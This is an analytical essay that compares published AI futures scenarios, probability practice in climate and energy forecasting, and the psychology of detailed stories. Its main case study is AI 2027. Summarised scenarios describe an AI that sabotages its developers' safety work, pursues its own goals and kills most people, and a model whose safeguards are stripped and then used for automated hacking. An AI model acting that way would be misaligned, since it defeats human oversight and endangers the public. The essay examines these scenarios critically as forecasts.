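Ordering scenarios by speed also groups together futures that have different causes. Progress could stall because the technology reaches a limit, investors lose interest, the public resists or governments intervene, and Hobbs and colleagues mention all of these. The difference matters to a government. If the technology has reached a limit, a ministry can safely plan around existing systems. If investors have merely lost interest, progress could resume when funding returns.

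The difference between speeds also depends on the end date. The authors call their 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary" and tried other figures. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the AI of Progress Accelerates could arrive in 2027, and at 3%, in 2034. With no acceleration it could still arrive by 2037, although energy shortages might prevent that. So for someone planning a power station or a pension system, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates may describe the same future, reached a few years sooner or later.

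### Keeping speed apart from success

The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, last updated in August 2026, goes further than the OECD by making speed the only difference between its three projections for the next 36 months. The projections are Plateau (5% probability), Continued Pace (50%) and Accelerated Pace (45%). The institute treats policy, adoption and the public's response as consequences of speed.

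Planners warn about three-step sets like this one because readers may take the middle scenario as the forecast. The probabilities reduce that risk here. A reader can see that the institute gives Continued Pace, the middle scenario, only an even chance and considers Accelerated Pace almost as likely. Without the numbers, Accelerated Pace might have looked like the extreme case.

For each of ten areas of life, such as work, health and education, the appliedAI Institute also describes what could happen "if done right". At work, people might need only 10 to 20 hours a week to keep their standard of living. In schools, every child might have a personal AI teacher. Because these outcomes are separate from the three speeds, readers can want one without thinking it probable. This improves on a triad, where the same scenario has to be both the best case and one end of the likely range.

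But the institute doesn't say which speed the good outcomes need. A 10-hour week seems hard to reach if AI barely improves, so some of them probably depend on fast progress as well as wise decisions. The institute also doesn't describe matching outcomes "if done wrong". Bad outcomes appear in the projections instead, and they often get worse with speed. Public finances, for example, go from manageable under Plateau to a possible crisis under Accelerated Pace. In health the order partly reverses, since faster progress brings better diagnosis. The set is better for not presenting slow progress as good in every area.

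The slow-to-fast order has a stronger influence on the institute's advice. The institute lists 33 measures, of which 20 are worth taking at any speed, eight apply to both Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace, and five apply to Accelerated Pace alone. None is specific to Plateau. The institute treats that projection as the lower limit and its measures as the minimum, so faster progress only adds to the list. Some policies would surely suit a plateau best, such as protecting public money from a collapse in AI shares or finding uses for half-empty data centres, but they have no obvious place in a set where the projections differ only in speed.

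The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tried to separate speed from success by giving each of the five scenarios in *The future of AI* two endings. The scenarios are based mainly on whether AI research done by AI leads to rapid progress and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

The endings of Plateau show both the strength and the weakness of this approach. In the scenario, good training data runs short and investors grow nervous, until a fictional company, FrontierAI, stakes its future on one enormous training run. In the ending "A bright winter", the run disappoints and share prices fall, but people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is cheap, useful and widely available. Few readers would guess from the word "plateau" that a slump in AI can be good for the public.

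In "Decentralised mayhem" the same training run succeeds. A rival then publishes a comparable model that anyone can download, a research group removes the model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments had declined to restrict such models, and few people heeded the developer's warnings. The two endings differ both in how good the AI is and in how people respond to it, so readers can't tell how much of the harm better policy would have prevented. They could have told if there had been an ending in which the training run succeeded and governments were ready.

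Still, CFG avoided a simple split between good and bad. Another of its scenarios, Big AI, has two endings. In one, growth is strong but workers and ethics are neglected, and in the other, a few companies are too powerful for governments to challenge. Neither sounds like a future that officials would happily adopt. CFG also states openly, among its main conclusions, that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even existing AI could change work and culture if enough people used it. The appliedAI Institute makes a similar point about its own plateau. Both sets make slow progress less reassuring, although they do so by assuming disruption in every scenario.

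### When the outcome is an axis

A scenario grid can also have an axis for who benefits. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and wrote eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. One axis is whether many developers or only one leads the way to AGI. The other is how AGI affects the power of the United States.

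| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leader | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In a grid of critical uncertainties, planners set the conditions and then work out who benefits. Pavel and colleagues make the benefit one of the conditions, so each story has to reach a result they fixed beforehand. They acknowledge that their two axes aren't fully independent. They chose four outcomes partly because the experts disliked framing the outcome as America simply winning or losing, and they looked for extreme possibilities rather than probable ones.

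The first scenario comes closest to being an official future. In it, the United States and its allies develop AGI safely, keep the necessary chips from their rivals and extend their lead. Pavel and colleagues start with it because it "reflects what many policymakers and technologists hope will come to pass", and they call it "a useful baseline" for the more worrying scenarios. Most people understand a baseline as what will happen if nothing intervenes, but this one describes what many people hope will happen.

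The paper does much to weaken the pull of its opening scenario. It lists what the scenario depends on, including cooperation among allies and a way of keeping AGI under control, and says it is unclear whether a technical lead would bring a lasting advantage at all. Few favoured scenarios get such thorough scrutiny. But the first implication it draws for policymakers is to invest in American leadership in research, development and recruiting talent, and the scenario's first assumption was that the United States leads in exactly those things. The advice may well be sound, but backcasting from that scenario would produce the same advice.

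The grid's omissions fit the same pattern. Pavel and colleagues considered a future in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of the rest of the world, but they folded it into the first two columns because such gains tend to favour one side. In Cold War 2, the United States and China end up with roughly equal AGI, and this counts as a gain for America's adversaries because America has lost its lead. The two scenarios in which AGI is halted are also bleak. In one, both powers cheat on a treaty, and in the other, China threatens war. No scenario lets an official test whether rough equality, or a treaty that held, might be tolerable. Pavel and colleagues say their set isn't comprehensive, but these gaps are all futures in which the United States would be safe without being ahead.

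### Two-way choices and the missing quadrant

A set of two futures has no middle scenario for readers to pick, but they may invent one. The technology publisher O'Reilly contrasts an "economic singularity", in which AI soon does most of the mental work that people do now, with a future in which AI is a normal technology that takes decades to spread. It then says that the most likely outcome is "something in between", perhaps with AI close to general intelligence in coding and text but ordinary in robotics. This third scenario is a reasonable guess, but it gets only a short paragraph, while the other two get most of the article. Readers who are given two scenarios may therefore adopt a middle one that nobody has examined.

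Scenarios with opposite outcomes can also rest on the same belief about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. If they are right, a pair of scenarios in which such an AI either saves or ruins the world covers a narrower range of futures than it appears to, because it leaves out those in which AI is not like that.

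Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) turned this complaint into a chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations, that hold back a capable AI's effects. People in the top left expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow AI down because they also think it would be unstoppable. People in the bottom right treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

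Kapoor and colleagues argue that the top right is neglected, the position where people take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, one side predicts that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. The other replies that discovering drugs was never the main obstacle, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply and ask how testing could become faster without becoming less safe. Neither side has much reason to ask this, because one expects the obstacle to vanish and the other expects it to stay.

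This is a strong argument against putting the debate on a single line. On a line from "AI changes everything" to "AI changes little", anyone who believes in powerful AI must also believe in rapid social change, but a person can hold the first belief without the second. The evidence that the top right is nearly empty is weaker. The authors don't count how many people hold each position, and they say that other organisations and thinkers already work there and that much of their own work builds on them. They were also announcing their own new research organisation, which they placed in that quadrant.

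The chart has a favoured position too. Each axis measures how seriously people take something, so those in the top right take both things seriously and everyone else falls short on at least one. Few readers would choose another corner. The chart also sorts attitudes rather than futures, so it can't be used directly to test a policy.

Both problems largely go away if the axes measure how capable AI becomes and how quickly organisations change. Each corner is then a possible future, and none is the obvious one to prefer. In one corner, AI becomes extremely capable while hospitals, courts and ministries go on working much as they do today, a future that doesn't fit on a line running only from slow to fast.

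## Scenarios published without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for the OECD's four speeds of AI progress because they thought the future of AI too uncertain, and they advise policymakers to consider the full range. GO-Science also leaves likelihood out of its 2026 set of scenarios. Both decisions are meant to stop readers from planning for a single future. But a ministry that uses either set still has to decide how much weight to give each scenario, and without probabilities its planners may fall back on the future they already expected.

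### The case for giving no numbers

Neither publisher sets out its reasoning at length, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The uncertainty about AI is too deep for anyone to put reliable probabilities on the scenarios.
2. If authors published probabilities anyway, readers would treat them as forecasts and plan for the likeliest scenario.
3. So authors shouldn't publish any.

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) use "deep uncertainty" as a technical term for situations in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how probable the inputs to their models are, or how to value the results. AI seems to qualify. For example, Hobbs and colleagues report a dispute over whether today's systems work mainly by sophisticated memorisation. If they do, progress could reach a limit that more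 computing power won't overcome.

GO-Science goes too far in claiming that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". It raised the bottom of its own capability range between 2023 and 2026 because of new data. Its first key finding is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", and it adds that by 2030 AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous than they are now. People can know that some futures are more likely than others without knowing each one's exact probability.

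GO-Science has a better reason for leaving out probabilities, because its scenarios overlap. It expects the real future to include parts of several scenarios, or to start in one and move into another. If two scenarios can both come partly true, it isn't clear what a 20% chance of either would mean. The OECD's scenarios have less of this problem. Even if AI advances quickly until 2027 and then stalls, it will be at some level of capability in mid-2030, and the OECD could divide the possible levels into bands and give each band a probability.

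Scenario planners have never agreed on whether to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, reviewed methods used since the Second World War and found that some planners look for the most probable future, some treat all their scenarios as equally likely, and others avoid probabilities. Hughes thinks planners can judge likelihood best when they study one market over a short period and know what the people in it want. Shell's study of the oil producers met those conditions. AI scenarios for 2030 also cover a short period, but they depend on rival governments and companies whose aims could change. This suggests authors could estimate the speed of AI progress with more confidence than, say, the level of global cooperation.

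The worry about how readers use numbers also seems reasonable. Lempert and colleagues warn of "misplaced concreteness", a phrase from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. They mean that decision-makers tend to treat any probability distribution as a true measure of what will happen, even if experts had little to base it on. They add that decision-makers find probabilities most credible when the numbers suit their values and priorities.

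Even if the uncertainty is deep and readers do misuse numbers, these facts justify omitting probabilities only if readers can manage without them.

### What readers do instead

Anyone who decides how much to spend preparing for a possible future acts as if it had some probability. Suppose preparing for very rapid AI progress would cost a ministry 10 units. The preparation would avert a loss of 50 if progress accelerates and achieve nothing in the other three OECD scenarios. The ministry can multiply 50 by the chance of acceleration and compare the result with the cost.

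| How the planner treats the scenarios | Chance of acceleration | Expected loss averted | Result after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all four equal weight | 25% | 12.5 | Gains 2.5 |
| Thinks acceleration unlikely | 10% | 5 | Loses 5 |
| Assumes "Progress Continues" | 0% | 0 | Loses 10 |

The preparation is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above 20%, since 20% of 50 is 10. All three planners have read the same scenarios, and their answers differ only because they supplied different probabilities themselves.

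Under equal weighting, each scenario's probability depends on how many scenarios are in the set. Splitting Progress Slows into two would make five scenarios at 20% each, and the ministry would only break even. With six scenarios, the preparation would no longer be worthwhile, even though nothing about AI had changed.

A planner who assumes Progress Continues has adopted an official future. The planner budgets as if acceleration had zero probability, despite not having judged it impossible, and might say if asked that it could well happen. The OECD's interviews make this mistake a little easier, because readers learn which scenarios match the experts' expectations but not how likely the experts thought the others were.

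A planner can also decide without probabilities. If the ministry doesn't prepare and progress accelerates, it will be 40 worse off than it could have been. If it prepares and progress doesn't accelerate, it will have wasted 10. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should therefore prepare. This is close to how scenario authors hope people will use their work, and it is a sensible rule when preparation is cheap.

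However, a ministry following the rule would act the same way whether the chance of acceleration was one in two or one in a thousand. If it applied the rule to every alarming scenario, it would soon run out of money. To avoid this, it would have to exclude some scenarios as too unlikely, which is a judgement of probability. Whoever chooses the scenarios has often made that judgement already.

### Forty climate scenarios

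Climate scientists argued about publishing scenarios without probabilities two decades before AI scenario writers did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. Six modelling teams wrote them, assuming that governments would adopt no policies to limit climate change. The IPCC described the scenarios as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". In 2001 it used them to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

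Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that year. According to the IPCC's later summary (2007), his side argued that if experts don't estimate probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably do it themselves, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the scenarios, disagreed. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess the most likely one.

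Later that month, *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), by the climate scientists Wigley and Raper, estimated how likely the IPCC's range of warming was. The IPCC had given no probabilities, so Wigley and Raper treated 35 of its scenarios as equally likely, as Schneider had said people would. They combined each scenario with 25 values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and five values for each of three other uncertain factors. This took 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They estimated a median warming of about 3.1°C, with a 90% chance of a figure between 1.7 and 4.9°C and a 0.6% chance of exceeding the IPCC's upper limit.

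Wigley and Raper stated openly that they had given each scenario equal weight, and said this assumption needed further study. The assumption had the same weakness as the ministry's equal weights. The scenarios were spread unevenly over the range of possible heating, so the parts of the range where modelling teams had written more scenarios counted for more. If specialists writing in *Science* used equal weights because they had nothing better, officials will probably do something similar, and they may not say so.

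*Uncertainty Analysis of Global Climate Change Projections* (Webster, Forest and colleagues, 2001), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated probabilities for emissions instead of weighting every scenario equally. Its median warming was 2.3°C, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 5.3°C. The study also used recent observations to constrain its climate model, so the weights don't explain the whole difference between the medians. Still, the gap of almost 0.8°C lends some support to the IPCC's caution, because any single official estimate would have hidden a real disagreement.

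Much the same group made a more modest request in *Uncertainty and climate change assessments* (Reilly, Stone and colleagues, 2001), asking the IPCC to put numbers on the few results that mattered most for policy, use a consistent method, and document how it reached those numbers. This seems easier to defend than assigning a probability to each of 40 scenarios.

Three years later, Lempert and colleagues, including Nakicenovic, proposed starting with a policy, finding the conditions under which it fails, and then asking how likely those conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice. For the ministry, that threshold is 20%. An official who puts the chance of acceleration at 30% and one who puts it at 60% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would prepare.

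Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach requires many subjective judgements, such as which models and policies to include, and that ordinary probability estimates may work better when science can define the problem closely or there are few ways to hedge. Someone still has to decide whether the chance of acceleration is above or below 20%. Schneider's objection applies to that decision too, since officials will make it alone if experts won't help them. But judging whether the chance is above or below a threshold is easier than giving an exact probability, and experts who refuse to give a figure may be willing to do it.

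### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers later replaced the 2000 scenarios with four pathways for greenhouse gases, again without probabilities. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause in 2100. Many scientists and journalists came to call it "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more about the climate.

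In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in *Nature*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 began as an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. They thought existing policies would lead to around 3°C of warming, well below what RCP8.5 implied. They wanted researchers to label the pathway an unlikely worst case, partly because exaggerating the danger could make cutting emissions seem hopeless.

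Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in defence of RCP8.5 later in 2020, arguing that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway. This is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways had not yet moved far apart. In another reply defending RCP8.5, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Judy Lawrence and colleagues (2020) rejected the proposed remedy as a basis for assessing climate risk.

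Unlikely scenarios are worth considering when the possible loss is large. If the ministry's preparation averted a loss of 500 instead of 50, it would be worth buying at any chance above 2%. An engineer designing a sea wall is often in that position, and might wrongly ignore a scenario described as "unlikely". This is an argument for using RCP8.5 as a stress test, which doesn't require believing that it will probably happen. Hausfather and Peters were objecting to people who used it as the expected future.

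Later work also suggests that researchers can usefully estimate how likely such pathways are. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compared the pathways with five sets of probabilistic simulations from four models of the economy and climate. The results suggest that RCP8.5's successor is unlikely for the second half of this century. The models could share mistakes, but these estimates are better guidance than a list of pathways without likelihoods.

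The history of RCP8.5 suggests that readers who get no probabilities may treat one scenario as the default instead of keeping several in mind. The default doesn't have to be comfortable or in the middle of the range, since RCP8.5 was at the top and described a future that almost nobody wanted. Readers of AI scenarios could make the same mistake with GO-Science's Take-Off by treating it as what will happen unless the government acts.

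### Solar power in the reference scenario

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises mostly rich countries on energy. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* has long included a cautious main scenario, in which governments keep their existing policies or carry out those they have announced. The IEA says its scenarios aren't forecasts, but companies and governments have often used the main one as a forecast because it looks like the neutral choice.

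The IEA's main scenario was a poor guide to solar power. In 2010 it had the world reaching about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. In edition after edition, the IEA raised its starting point to match what people had already built, then showed yearly installations staying roughly level or growing slowly, while actual installations kept rising fast.

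The IEA has a partial defence. Its scenario described what would follow from a given set of policies, and it wasn't wrong just because governments then adopted stronger ones. China's support for solar manufacturing and installation, for example, helped make panels far cheaper than most people had expected. But solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades, and after several misses in the same direction, readers had good reason to doubt the assumptions about cost and growth as well.

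Publishing probabilities might not have fixed this. Analysts who expected slow growth would probably have given rapid growth a low probability, and the number would have made their mistake look more scientific. But it would also have made them easier to hold to account. If the IEA had given solar a 5% chance of growing as fast as it did, critics could have asked after a few editions why the 5% outcome kept happening. Instead, the IEA could answer each time that its scenario was not a forecast.

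### Whether numbers help

The appliedAI Institute does attach probabilities to its projections, including 45% for Accelerated Pace. At that probability, the ministry's preparation costs 10 and averts an expected loss of 22.5. Preparing would still avert slightly more than it costs if the true chance were half as high, so the ministry only needs to believe that the institute's estimate isn't far too high.

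The appliedAI Institute estimated its probabilities by judgement and published its reasons, which lets readers find weak points. It looked at four drivers of progress, such as the use of AI in AI research, and weighted them roughly equally. It gives Plateau only 5%, partly because all four drivers would have to reverse at the same time. But it also says that the drivers depend on one another and that, in a plateau, constraints in one area hold back all the others. If so, a single serious obstacle might be enough to cause a plateau, and 5% may be too low. The 45% for Accelerated Pace relies partly on public predictions by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose companies sell AI.

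The institute's wording can also make its probabilities less useful. It calls Continued Pace the "baseline" and says that it expects this outcome, although it gives that projection a 45% chance of being right. A reader who remembers "baseline" but forgets the 45% will plan for one future, perhaps more confidently because an institute has calculated the odds. The institute does tell organisations to prepare for both continued and accelerated progress, which fits its probabilities.

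The institute has also listed eight kinds of event that would make it revise the probabilities. For example, if METR found that AI could complete tasks longer than 24 hours, the institute would give more weight to acceleration. Five would move the estimate towards acceleration and two towards a plateau, while the effect of a geopolitical disruption would depend on the circumstances. None would specifically shift weight from Accelerated Pace back to Continued Pace. Evidence that AI-written code wasn't speeding up research might justify that shift, but the institute hasn't planned to look for it and could be slow to notice it.

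The institute's probabilities seem to make one future less dominant, but they are difficult to check. The institute describes the boundary between its two likelier projections mostly in words, such as whether capabilities "compound rapidly", so in 2029 people could disagree about which projection came true. Anyone could check the task lengths in Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios in 2030, but those scenarios have no probabilities. If the OECD's measurable scenarios had probabilities, a ministry could compare these with its own 20% threshold now and find out later how accurate they were.

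## Detailed single stories and the line between forecast and recommendation

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells one story about the arrival of superhuman AI, often month by month. It gives many dates and figures, so readers can check it against the news.

A single story gives officials only one future in which to try out a policy, but it shows how each event leads to the next. Writers who give five futures a few pages each can skip over how the world gets from one year to another, while a long story requires them to decide who acts first, what everyone else knows by then, and how much computing power each side has. However, most of their uncertainty ends up in notes and side boxes, where fewer people will look.

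### The plot of *AI 2027*

The nonprofit AI Futures Project produced the story. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up AI research. Early in 2027 its systems learn to do all the company's coding, and Chinese spies steal one of them. By the end of the year AI is far better than the best people at every mental task, which is the story's definition of superintelligence. Before then, OpenBrain's AI develops goals of its own. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company managers and officials must then decide whether to stop using the system, with China only two months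 behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The AI designs a successor that serves the AI's own goals, governments hand over more and more decisions, and in 2030, once robots can keep the economy going without people, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to a kind of AI whose written reasoning people can check, and outside researchers join the safety work. Together they build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. That gives a few people enormous power, which they happen to use fairly well.

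### Whether two endings make a preferred future

AI 2027 states that its story "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is "predictive accuracy". The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added a more hopeful one. In episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Lifland said they also added the second ending because they wanted to work out what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

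*AI 2027* prefers its slowdown ending but considers the race ending likelier, so it doesn't present a single future as both likely and desirable. The slowdown is still the obvious candidate for a favoured scenario, since people survive in it, the race ending is coloured red, and *AI 2027* says outright that choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race. However, it doesn't endorse many of the other choices in either ending. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the race ending the only realistic one and criticises the "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown than it should.

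Readers may not keep forecast and recommendation apart. One early commenter, listing what people should do if the story was right, suggested publicising it so that politicians would push for the slowdown. *LessDoom*, a reply that broadly accepts the story's dates, still objects to the pair of endings despite the disclaimers. Two reactions don't show what most readers thought, but people who are shown two futures and die in one of them will probably start hoping for the other, whatever the disclaimers say.

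The AI Futures Project had more than two endings to choose from for *AI 2027*. Before publication it ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played companies and governments from April 2027 onwards. According to the project's *About Us* page, the AI followed human intentions in only some games, governments sometimes left everything to the leading company, and a few games ended in a world war. The project has also offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, and one adviser wrote another branch, but most readers will know only the two endings on the main page.

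The assumptions that the two endings of *AI 2027* share may influence readers more than the differences between them. The endings split only in the autumn of 2027, so they share everything before that, including a single leading company, a close race with China, and AI that turns against its makers. A reader can dislike both endings and still come away believing these assumptions. *AI 2027* does argue for them, in long supplements on computing power, timing, security and the goals an AI might have. But Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, noted that many people had missed the supplements, which he thought turned a "cool story" into a serious contribution.

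The title misled people too. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that they didn't know when AGI would arrive. When they published, 2027 had been their single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, all the earlier years together 15%, and spread the other 65% thinly over the years afterwards. This person thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but that AGI will probably arrive later. A reader who took the title to mean "probably by 2027" was therefore more confident of AGI by that date than the authors were.

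### What detail does to belief

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less likely to come true exactly as told, but psychologists have found that it can make the story more convincing.

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second event can't be likelier than the first, because it includes the first. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, and the first group's was 0.14%. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy when they published the results in 1983. The invasion made the break in relations easier to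 believe because it gave the forecasters a reason for it.

The same paper suggests that the fallacy depends partly on how people think about the question. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked instead for the number of men out of 100, only 25% did. Readers of a scenario might likewise do better if they asked in how many of 100 possible futures its main events would all happen.

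Simply imagining an event can have a similar effect. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did. Carroll found much the same when people imagined a college football team's coming season. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter gave some householders in Arizona information about cable television and asked others to picture themselves using it. About 47% of those who pictured it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the rest.

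In 1991 Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people imagined or explained possible events. He concluded that people who do this temporarily treat the event as true, then notice and interpret evidence in ways that fit it. Afterwards they don't fully return to their earlier view. Making people consider an alternative reduced the effect. That supports the AI Futures Project's decision to write a second ending, but because this alternative starts in late 2027, it doesn't weaken belief in the two and a half years before it.

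These studies mostly concern short descriptions and everyday events, and none tested readers of a long account of superintelligence. *AI 2027* still relied on a similar effect. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that this was one reason to write one.

A future can also seem less likely because it is hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues found that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it. Lifland's team spent some time trying to write a good ending that would work even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Lifland thinks this taught them something useful about how hard such an outcome would be to achieve. He may be right, since the attempts failed over specific problems,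 such as what rival governments would have to agree to. But a future can also be hard to write for reasons unrelated to its likelihood.

### Multiplying the steps

A story with ten steps illustrates the arithmetic behind the conjunction fallacy. If each step has a 90% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the first two is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily find the whole story convincing, even though it probably won't happen.

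Some steps in *AI 2027* are far less likely than 90%. Lifland recalls putting the chance that the AI develops the particular goals it does in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%. Adding one step with a 15% chance to the ten steps above would lower the story's chance from 35% to about 5%.

A critic who multiplies together the probabilities of every detail in *AI 2027* proves only that events won't follow its exact path, which the scenario accepts. This doesn't tell us much about the ending, because many goals besides those in the story would also lead the AI to turn on people. To judge the danger, a reader would multiply only the probabilities of the steps that the ending needs, then add the chances of reaching it by other routes. The steps that matter most are probably that AI comes to do AI research without people, that it acquires goals which conflict with ours, and that nobody stops it in time.

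Lifland also pointed out the opposite mistake. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, an author who always picks each month's most likely outcome will never include it. Yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three (1 − 0.97³⁶), so a story without one is probably wrong. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, but that more would have given critics easier targets.

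### Checking the story against events

The best defence of so much detail is that people can tell if the story turns out to be wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Even God Can't Skip the Bureaucrats* (2025) described the story's "extreme concreteness" as easy to test afterwards but harder to get right. A statement such as "AI will transform the economy" is consistent with almost any outcome.

Detail also lets critics look for contradictions before any of the events are due. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) found one in the race ending, where the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about where it is today. Yet a chart in *AI 2027* has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and a world that can do that ought to be much better at stopping a biological weapon, too. One could reply that the same AI would control the new defences, but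 the criticism is still about something specific. *AI 2027* has encouraged this kind of criticism by offering $100 for each error and at least $250 to anyone who changes its authors' minds about an important forecast.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's first year with what had happened. They estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace on the figures they could measure.

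| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| Other American companies are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months |

The overall grade depends on how one weights the predictions. By the AI Futures Project's count, seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. If every prediction counted equally, the average pace would be 75% of what was predicted, but Lifland and Kokotajlo gave equal weight to each category of prediction, which made the story look less accurate. They also found a mistake in a published graph of how quickly AI would take on longer coding tasks. AI was progressing at 66% of the pace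 predicted by the faulty curve, but was slightly ahead of a typical curve from the model behind the story.

Later results were closer to the story. In July the pair raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", seemed less accurate. In it, the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research and directs most new chips to one enormous site, but by August there was no sign of either.

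Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasters over the previous 18 months and found that nearly all had expected slower progress than occurred. *AI 2027* forecast somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it wasn't far off by Todd's measures, which is a good record for such a specific story.

However, nearly all the graded predictions concern 2025 and 2026, for which AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends. The scenario itself called this part "substantially more grounded" than what followed. The events readers are most likely to remember, such as the AI's betrayal and the committee's vote, come later and rest on different arguments. Being right about revenue in 2025 is decent evidence of understanding the AI industry, but poor evidence of knowing what a superintelligence would want. The mistake about the Chinese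 government suggests that AI 2027's predictions may be better on technology than on politics, although one mistake isn't much to go on.

### How the authors changed their minds

Detail can make a story harder to revise. Kokotajlo's median forecast was around 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, but it had moved later by publication. Lifland says shifting the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes. The accompanying forecasts were much easier to update, and the team has updated them repeatedly.

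| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | AI does any coding task as well as the best engineers, faster and more cheaply | Median of 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | A leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | A leading company would rather lose its human AI researchers than its AI ones | 50% before 2029 |
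| November 2026 | All the authors of that month's update | The same | Likely in 2027 |

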